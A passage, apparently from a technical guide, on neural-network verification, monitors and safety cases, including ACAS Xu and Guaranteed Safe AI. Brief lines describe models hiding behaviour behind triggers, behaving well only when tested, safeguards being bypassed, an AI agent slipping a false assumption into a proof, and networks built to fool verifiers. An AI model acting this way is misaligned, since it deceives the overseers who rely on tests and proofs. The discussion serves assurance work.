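| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
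| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94 per cent depends on the mix of problems. The sentence filters account for almost a third of the claims, though without them α,β-CROWN would still have settled 91 per cent. The teams also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track. An assessor should therefore not expect the same result on their own network.

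The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about a network. The tool settled every claim about VGG-16, an image classifier, but failed on more than a third of the claims about vision transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The size of the input range also matters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of the VGG-16 claims allow changes to only a single pixel.

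Many of the proved claims cover only a very small range of inputs. In one benchmark on indoor robots, the tools checked whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. One tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 99 of these 100 claims. A robot's camera moves much further than that in ordinary use.

Proving more about a network usually requires training it with verification in mind. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. One network classified 83.5 per cent of the original pictures correctly, and the verifier could certify 66 per cent when every colour value in a picture could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57 per cent correctly,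 with 35.5 per cent certified. Across six such networks, 5 per cent of the 60,000 checks had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

The tools also take some skill to use, and several need commercial licences or tuning for each problem. SuperSimple, a basic entry meant to show what a non-expert could achieve, settled 46 per cent of the claims.

### The distance to language models

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, is small compared with a current language model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an openly released model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers.

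Larger and faster verifiers would not solve the whole problem, because a proof needs a precise claim. A requirement such as "never helps anyone to make a weapon" is not an inequality about the network's outputs, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the dangerous requests.

The competition's sentence filters show what researchers can do now. One filter recognises questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. For each sentence, the researchers wrote variants with the same meaning, and a language model converted each one into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then drew the smallest box containing all of that sentence's variants and asked whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in it.

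The proof covers a filter with one hidden layer of 128 units, but not the chatbot or the language model that produces the numbers. An unusual rephrasing may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refutations can't be counted as 662 sentences that would fool the filter. Such a filter could still be a useful part of a larger system.

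### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it only needs to give the network inputs and see its outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method first changes the system so that it classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

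Suppose the network answers "cyclist" on noisy copies with a probability of at least pA, and gives every other answer with a probability of at most pB. The smoothed system's answer then cannot change if someone alters the picture by less than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

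Altering the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, and in the worst case it would lower the probability of "cyclist" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raise that of a rival answer from 0.1 to 0.5. Any smaller shift leaves "cyclist" ahead, regardless of the network's internal structure.

The radius measures the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who stays within 0.64 could change a single value by almost 0.64. In a small colour picture with 3,072 values, the attacker could instead change all of them by about 0.0115 each, or 3 steps out of 255. The theorem does not cover a slightly rotated picture, because rotation can change many pixels by a lot.

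The formula is exact, but nobody knows the true pA, so the assessor has to estimate it from samples. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies produce "cyclist", the assessor can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that pA is at least about 0.9. An assessor who certified 10,000 pictures this way should therefore allow for about ten false certificates.

Sampling more copies increases the certifiable radius only slowly. At σ = 0.5, the largest radius the assessor can certify is about 1.2 if all 1,000 copies agree, and about 1.9 if all 100,000 agree. Adding more noise would also increase the radius, but the network would then have to recognise cyclists in noisier pictures.

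The guarantee also covers only the smoothed system, not the original network run without the noise. The smoothed system has to run the network many times for each decision, which may be too slow for a braking system.

Some of the competition's verifiers also give statistical answers. Two include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks. Another, SobolBox, can report that a claim holds when sampling and searching find no violation, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". An assessor who receives a "verified" result should ask which method produced it.

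### Rounding in the deployed network

A proof usually treats the network as a formula over exact numbers, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A unit in a neural network may add hundreds of numbers in an order that depends on the chip and the software, so the same weights can give slightly different answers on different machines.

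The verifier may round too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt part of the calculation whenever the error exceeded one in a million, but said this did not guarantee soundness. Their ACAS Xu results were therefore very strong evidence, but not strictly proofs.

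In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that the problem has practical consequences. They developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding its bounds outwards. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough. It ensures that the bounds contain the exact output of the network's formula, but the deployed network computes a rounded output, which may lie outside them. To demonstrate this, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions. These networks misled every verifier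 tested.

Somebody would have to build such a network on purpose, so the result is most worrying when an assessor doesn't trust the developer. In a network trained in the ordinary way, rounding matters mainly when a claim holds by a very small margin. The small network's y never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, so rounding does not threaten a proof that y ≤ 1.5. A claim that y ≤ 1 has no margin, and a rounding error in the last digit could make it false.

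Even the competition's judges have had trouble with rounding. They used to accept a counterexample that violated a claim to within a small tolerance. Suppose the claim is that y stays below 1.00005. This is true, but at (1, 0) y is 1, which is within 0.0001 of a violation. One tool could have proved the claim while another offered (1, 0) as a counterexample, and the judges could have accepted both answers. In 2026 they began to run every counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but still dependent on the software.

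### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers have bugs, like any other programs. If a tool reports a false counterexample, anyone can run the network on it and see that it doesn't violate the claim. A false proof is much harder to notice, because the tool gives no input to test.

In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain counterexamples that ordinary attacks were unlikely to find. If a verifier reports that such a network satisfies the property these counterexamples violate, the verifier is wrong. The method exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

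The α,β-CROWN team proposed one of the benchmarks in the 2026 competition, a set of 60 claims, some with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN itself received one penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight. Over the whole main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave only the one on its own team's benchmark. The published counts do not separate false proofs from bad counterexamples, although false proofs are far more dangerous to an assessor.

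A competition without planted violations can miss false proofs. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about the vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks and settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 claims. A program that answered "proved" to every transformer claim would also have scored 100 per cent. Kaulen and colleagues note that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples.

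### Checkable proofs and their cost

The best protection against a faulty verifier is to make it write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. For the claim that y ≤ 1.5 on the small network, the proof could be a short record with two cases, x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2. In the first case, y = x1 − x2, and adding x1 ≤ 1 to −x2 ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1. The second case is the same with the inputs swapped. The checker needs only to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right. It can calculate with exact fractions and doesn't need any information about how the verifier found the proof.

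The verifier has to store the reasons for closing each case, so the record grows with the number of cases. Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits for its first ACAS Xu property alone. The checker then has to go through every stored reason, using slower arithmetic if the check is to be exact. Katz and colleagues proposed checkable proofs as future work in 2017. Researchers have since built verifiers that produce them, but Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

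Running a second verifier is easier, and a disagreement between the two is a clear warning. Agreement is weaker evidence if the tools share code. SuperSimple, for example, computes bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could affect both. An assessor can also first test any verifier on networks with planted counterexamples, which takes little effort but can reveal only some of the verifier's bugs.

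These remedies do not deal with rounding in the deployed network, since a checker can confirm a proof that assumes exact arithmetic even though the real machine rounds its results. An assessor can require a safety margin larger than the expected rounding error, but this leaves some true claims unproved. For a system as small as ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran's method of rounding the inputs and running the network on every combination avoids the problem, if the runs use the same software and type of chip as the aircraft.

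## From a proof about the network to the safety of the whole system

Reluplex proved that the ACAS Xu networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the intruder is straight ahead. This is an open-loop result about single outputs. Bak and Tran tried to prove the closed-loop requirement that no encounter which begins outside the system's range ends in a near mid-air collision, but could not because the requirement is false. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu fail in the same way.

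### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system: its sensors are perfect, the ownship carries out every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Real encounters are harder. But if the aircraft nearly collide under these assumptions, the cause can't be a noisy sensor or a slow pilot.

An encounter can begin in infinitely many ways, so Bak and Tran started from the near collisions and traced them back in time. To make this possible, they altered the system so that it rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before it runs a network. All situations that round to the same values form a cell, and a network gives the same answer everywhere in a cell. The search has four steps:

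1. Divide all possible near collisions into small sets. In the first attempt, each set covered a 500-foot square of positions, 100 feet per second of each aircraft's speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. There were 1,267,200 sets, counting the five possible last advisories and whether or not the aircraft were closing vertically.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following. If they are closing head-on at 1,000 feet per second and are now 400 feet apart, they were 1,400 feet apart a second ago. The calculation is exact even for turns, because the equations are linear while the turn rate stays constant.
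3. Round these earlier states and run the networks on them, to check whether the system would really have given that advisory. Discard the states where it would have given a different one, since they could not have led to this near collision.
4. If a remaining state lies beyond 60,760 feet, stop, because an encounter that starts there ends in a near collision. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the remaining states. If no states remain, no valid encounter leads to this set.

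If the search finds no failure in any set, the rounded system is safe. If it finds one, the rounding might be the cause, so Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. When the original system avoids the collision, they make the cells smaller and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real failure in the original.

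### What the search found

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a near collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one, the ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear, and less than a minute later the aircraft were 309 feet apart. Retraining the networks to cover a longer range might fix this.

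In another, more worrying case, a fast intruder was coming up from behind and the ownship had already left its path. The system ordered a turn that put the ownship back in front of the intruder. Without the system, the aircraft would have missed each other. Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by how many near collisions it prevents overall in simulation, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing some collisions.

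A third failure looks like an ordinary programming fault. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the direction of the intruder passed from −180 degrees to 180. These two angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input probably caused the failure.

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using smaller cells, they proved the rounded system safe in this range after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The rounded system failed again between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a near collision at 964 feet per second using the original networks.

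This proof has little practical value for ACAS Xu. Few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second, which is about 680 miles per hour. The proof also covers only the rounded system and checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could account for the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states.

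An assessor could also have obtained a reassuring proof by choosing convenient speeds. An earlier study of a similar but simpler system fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran used those speeds and proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute.

Random simulation was much worse at finding the failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same favourable assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch averaged about 17 near collisions. With the aircraft closing vertically, all 150 million encounters produced only about seven. In the same-altitude runs, no near collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search found one at 882.

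A single batch of simulations of the second kind with no failures would have supported the claim that fewer than two in a million such encounters fail. That claim would have been true for that mix of encounters, but the batch would not have shown that the system can steer an aircraft into danger.

### Proving which advice is safe

Bak and Tran's search has to start again whenever someone retrains the networks. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend. It first proves which advice is safe in which situations, without looking at the system, and then compares the system's advice with the result.

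Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot receives advice from the system to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. If she responds at once with an upward acceleration of a quarter of gravity, she reaches that rate after about 3 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. After about 5.6 seconds she is 100 feet above the intruder, or higher if she climbs faster than required. That is enough to avoid a near mid-air collision as defined for ACAS Xa. Until then the intruder must stay more than 500 feet away horizontally, so the advice is safe if the aircraft start at least about 5,000 feet apart (500 + 5.6 × 800).

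Jeannin and colleagues did this calculation with symbols instead of numbers, so the result covers any speed, height and rate of climb. In the full model, the pilot has up to five seconds to react and may steer the wrong way during that time.

Their model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with separate decisions. In each round, ACAS X may keep its current advisory or choose any new one that passes the safety test, and the pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory. The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that if the first advisory passes the test, no sequence of such rounds leads to a near mid-air collision. The proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022).

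The real ACAS X looks up its advice in tables of scores, one of which has 38 million points. Jeannin and colleagues compared the advice at the tables' grid points with the regions they had proved safe. Some parts of the tables passed, but in others they found situations where following the advice could lead to a near mid-air collision. They reported these to the developers.

Some of those mismatches may have been harmless, because the 2015 analysis counted an advisory as safe only if the pilot could safely follow it for ever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore also accepted advice that a later advisory could still correct. They report that this analysis revealed unexpected behaviour in the system.

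The 2015 study's comparison also did not cover how ACAS X, in flight, interpolates between grid points or adjusts the scores for nearby ground and other equipped aircraft. The proof assumes that no aircraft turns, that sensors are perfect and that the pilot follows the system's advice. Because of this last assumption, it does not cover the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which Jeannin and colleagues mention. That collision happened after TCAS, the older system, and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

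### Proving a monitor instead of the network

Engineers could also build the safe regions into the aircraft to block any unsafe advice in flight, instead of using them to check a table in advance. A learned controller would propose each action, and a simple program, called a monitor or shield, would decide whether to allow it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield gives the learning program a list of safe actions and lets it choose freely among them. This protects the system during training as well as in use.

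Take a car that decides every half second whether to accelerate or brake, with a cyclist standing ahead. The monitor allows acceleration only if the car could speed up for one more interval and still stop in time:

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, T the interval, A its acceleration, B its braking and d the distance to the cyclist. The first two terms give the distance the car covers while it accelerates, and the third gives its stopping distance from the new speed. At 20 metres per second, with A = 2 and B = 7, the total is 10.25 + 31.5, or about 41.8 metres. The monitor therefore allows the car to accelerate if the cyclist is 50 metres ahead, but forces it to brake if she is 38 metres ahead.

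In the proof, the car counts as safe if it could stop in time by braking now. When the monitor allows acceleration, the test guarantees that the car will still be safe half a second later. When the monitor forces the car to brake, the car remains safe because it is already stopping. A car that starts safe therefore stays safe. The argument does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so the controller can be a neural network of any size.

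Justified Speculative Control (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) is a general way to obtain such monitors. Engineers write a controller as a set of actions, each with a condition for when the controller may take it, and prove that every permitted choice is safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the example of a train to describe how a mechanical rewriting step then turns the proved controller into a monitor.

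The engineers must make assumptions about the physics. Suppose the cyclist is 42 metres ahead, which is barely far enough for the monitor to let the car accelerate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 47 metres to stop, so it hits her. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the car has on a wet road. Engineers can use the worst braking they have measured instead, though the monitor will then intervene more often. The assumption that the cyclist stands still must also be correct.

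Justified Speculative Control includes a second monitor to detect wrong assumptions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the controller monitor checks the proposed action, while the model monitor checks whether the real system moves as the model predicts. For example, the model predicts that the car will slow by at least 3.5 metres per second if it brakes for half a second. If the car slows by only 3 metres per second, the model is wrong. But the model monitor can detect this error only after the car has started to brake, which may be too late.

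The monitor also needs the cyclist's position. Fulton and Platzer's method takes numbers such as distance and speed as input, and in the braking system these come from the learned detector. If the detector misses the cyclist, the monitor has no obstacle to check against and lets the car accelerate. A proved monitor can therefore protect people from a network's bad decisions but not from wrong information about the scene. The approach suits aircraft better because they can get each other's positions from conventional sensors and from data they exchange.

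### Guaranteed safe AI

Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to apply the same pattern to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable
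- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that anyone can check

In the braking example, the world model is the set of equations for the car's motion, the specification is that the car never reaches the cyclist, and the verifier is the program that checks the proof. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

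The world model is there because harm happens outside the software. The proof that y ≤ 1.5 in the small network needs no world model, but it also says nothing about whether anyone gets hurt. Skalse and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data |
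| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models, which people test against known science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The simulators that learn from driving video would be at Level 1. Skalse and colleagues think engineers could reach Level 4 or 5 by writing a model by hand for a known or controlled environment. That seems generous. Bak and Tran wrote their model by hand and anyone can read it, but it is not a sound simplification of real traffic because real intruders turn.

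Their main argument for this effort is that tests cannot provide the same assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could hide a harmful behaviour behind a trigger that outsiders have no practical way to discover. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof about every input does not depend on how the system behaves when observed, which is an advantage over testing language-model agents in simulated environments.

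### Whether anyone can model the world and define harm

Critics of this programme mostly accept that proofs work for software, but doubt that proofs can establish much about the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what a drug or a virus will do. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The critics also point to chip design, where engineers value proofs highly but can verify only small parts of a design, even though the object of the proof is already made of ones and zeros.

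Proponents reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification, and that it can allow for ignorance by covering a range of possibilities. For physics, Skalse and colleagues suggest relying on current theories where they are known to be accurate, and requiring in the specification that the system stay within those limits. They concede that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

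They avoid predicting human behaviour. Instead, the model includes everything a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case. In Jeannin and colleagues' model, for example, the pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advice.

How well this works depends on how much the list includes. Bak and Tran note that the system can clearly be unsafe if an intruder is faster than the ownship and deliberately steers towards it. A model that allows every possible intruder therefore makes the safety claim false, while a model that allows only straight flight leaves out real traffic. There may be a set of manoeuvres between these extremes that is realistic and still permits a proof. Engineers have a reasonable chance of finding it for aircraft, which have known limits on speed and turning, but no such limits are known for what millions of people might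 do with a chatbot's answers.

Harm and causation are also hard to define formally, as Skalse and colleagues agree, though theoretical definitions exist. They suggest defining harm for particular contexts, using several specifications at once, or having a program learn the specifications. A learned specification brings back the original difficulty, because someone has to check that it matches what people mean by harm.

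Part of the dispute is about how strongly to argue for formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, wants it used alongside other methods but thinks that many papers claim far too much for it. By contrast, Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. As evidence that such bounds are feasible, he describes a network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted the network's method and rewrote it as a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition, which the cyclist detector's task lacks.

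### From gatekeepers to secure software

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, founded it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy supply under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

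The programme has since moved away from that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the work on specialised AI models because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The agency later dropped a planned second phase of applications that control physical systems. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

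ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now builds open-source tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs, and it applies them first to cybersecurity. According to its web page, eight projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

Software is a sensible target because claims about it need much less of a world model, and choosing it also avoids the hardest part of the 2024 proposal. If the projects succeed, they will show that AI can help secure a program, but not that anyone can prove an AI system harmless in a hospital or on a road.

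### What cheaper proofs would change

Proofs about software have worked before. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the work of writing a proof, which grew quickly with the size of the system.

AI could greatly reduce the effort of writing proofs. A language model can propose thousands of proof steps, and a small proof checker, called a kernel, rejects any that are wrong. Dalrymple thinks a kernel is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases.

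In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA says it is an open question how far AI-written proofs can go, and plans to run its projects in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep adjusting their aims. Better methods also reduce the work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shortens one part of the ACAS X proof from more than 200 steps to 16.

If proofs took less work to produce, an assessor could ask for a new one after every software update, or for a machine-checked version of an argument that engineers now make informally. But Ammann points out that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit.

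For example, the requirement that y ≥ 0.001 is false for the small network, because y is zero when the inputs are equal. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to prove it, and the agent adds the assumption that x1 is always at least 0.001 greater than x2. Then y = x1 − x2, the requirement follows in one line, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Only a person who reads the assumption and knows that the inputs can be equal in use will notice that it excludes the cases where the requirement fails. In a real system, such an assumption could be one line among thousands.

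People have to measure whether intruder aircraft fly straight and how well a car brakes in the rain, and they have to repeat the measurements when conditions change. A proof would not establish these facts, even if it were easier to produce.

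## Combining the evidence and deciding whether it suffices

A proof, a simulated failure rate and a clean code analysis each cover a different part of a system, so someone still has to argue that together they show the system is safe enough to use. Engineers call this argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also lists the assumptions behind the evidence, so that people can check them once the system is in use.

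### A safety case for a shuttle with a monitor

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a closed factory site at up to 10 metres per second. A neural network controls the speed. A separate monitor, a short conventional program, gets the distance to the nearest obstacle from a radar and brakes if the shuttle is about to come too close to stop. A "demand" is any occasion when something is in the shuttle's path and prompt braking would avoid a collision. The top claim is that the shuttle hits something on fewer than one demand in 100,000.

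By the 3/n rule, supporting this claim through simulation alone would take 300,000 runs without a failure. The company instead does 3,000, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the controller by itself, and relies on the monitor for the remaining reduction in the failure rate.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption to watch in operation |
|---|---|---|
| The controller alone fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 | 3,000 clean closed-loop runs, in a simulator checked against recorded stops | People step out no more suddenly than in the simulated runs |
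| The monitor's rule always brakes early enough | Mathematical proof | The brakes respond within 0.5 seconds and slow the shuttle by at least 5 m/s²; nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s |
| The monitor's program follows the rule | Sound static analysis, tests derived from the requirements, a verified compiler | The installed file is the one the assessor examined |
| The radar reports the right distance | Trials on the site with people, pallets and vehicles | The radar stays clean and aligned |
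| The monitor can overrule the controller | Staged faults on the real shuttle | Nobody changes the wiring or the priority of commands |
| Sudden braking does not itself injure anyone | Simulated and real emergency stops | Passengers stay seated |

Assessing the monitor requires all these kinds of evidence because none is enough alone. The proof covers only whether the rule is right, and the code analysis covers only whether the program follows it, so neither would reveal a radar that gets only a weak echo from a person in a padded coat. The evidence about the radar is probably the weakest, since trials include only the objects that someone thought to bring.

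A reviewer should also look for missing rows. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) warns that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as required. Waymo's school-bus problem arose this way, when a new prediction method interacted with an old feature. A list of claims about separate parts can easily miss such a failure, so at least some tests should run the whole shuttle with the monitor switched on.

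### Why the two numbers can be multiplied

If the controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, multiplying the two gives the top claim's figure of 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out when this multiplication is valid. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A probably contains faults, so an assessor can claim only that it fails rarely. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning it never fails.

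Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would usually be a mistake, because a common cause such as fog can make both fail at once. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives an approximate formula for two networks with the same failure rate p:

joint failure rate ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p = 0.001 and no correlation, the two networks fail together in one case in a million. With a correlation of only 0.1, they fail together in about 101 cases in a million.

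Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that channel B is imperfect instead of its failure rate. Applied to the shuttle, the argument has three steps:

1. Assume the worst about a faulty monitor, namely that it fails on every demand where the controller fails.
2. Both then fail only if the controller fails on this demand and the monitor has a fault.
3. The controller's chance of failing varies between demands and may be higher in fog. But the monitor either has a fault or does not, and fog cannot change that. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied: 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

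The figure of one collision per 100,000 demands is an average over two possibilities, not a steady rate. There is a 99 per cent chance that the monitor is perfect and prevents every collision, and a 1 per cent chance that it is faulty and the shuttle may collide as often as once in 1,000 demands. If the company buys 500 shuttles with the same monitor, either all of them will have the fault or none will.

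The 1 in 100 figure is also hard to justify. To derive it from experience with 95 per cent confidence, an assessor would need a record of about 300 comparable monitors, all found to be faultless. Hardly anyone will have such a record, so the figure is based mostly on expert judgement about how simple the monitor is and how good the analysis was. The multiplication is sound, but it can't make this estimate more reliable.

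### When shared assumptions break the calculation

An assessor is uncertain about both numbers, and the reasons for doubting one are often reasons for doubting the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, call this epistemic dependence. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the engineers understood the site. If they did, the controller fails on 1 demand in 2,000 and the monitor has a 1 in 200 chance of a fault. If they did not, both numbers are eleven times as high. The weighted averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. But the bound on joint failure, calculated separately for each case and then averaged, is about 3.3 in 100,000, more than three times the original 1 in 100,000.

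A mistake shared by both channels has a larger effect. For example, the simulator and the proof might both assume flat ground when the site has a steep loading ramp. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a mistake makes both channels fail on every demand, the bound rises to about 101 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the shared mistake. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for dependence between the channels and still get a cautious bound from estimates of three numbers. The assessor still has to justify those estimates, and more simulated runs on flat ground would not help with that.

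The calculation also fails if the monitor relies on a learned component. Suppose the company replaces the radar with the camera network that the controller uses. This network is known to miss people sometimes, so the chance that the monitor is imperfect rises from 1 in 100 to 1. The bound goes back to 1 in 1,000, and the monitor adds nothing to the argument, although it may still prevent some collisions.

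Some developers have tried to show that learned channels fail almost independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. It argues that if separate sensing systems fail nearly independently, developers need on the order of 100,000 examples to test each one, instead of a billion to test the combination. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption of near independence. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which concerns driverless freight trains, proposes a way to test that assumption. It records which pixels each of two channels relied on and uses a standard statistical test to check whether those patterns are independent. The calculation covers only failures that remain after the system has detected and dealt with common causes. The test could reveal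 that two networks rely on the same parts of the picture. Passing it is weaker evidence, because the joint failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in the data.

Finally, a monitor can cause harm by acting when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such failures in monitored aircraft systems. The shuttle's safety case needs its row on sudden braking for the same reason.

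### Relying on the whole system

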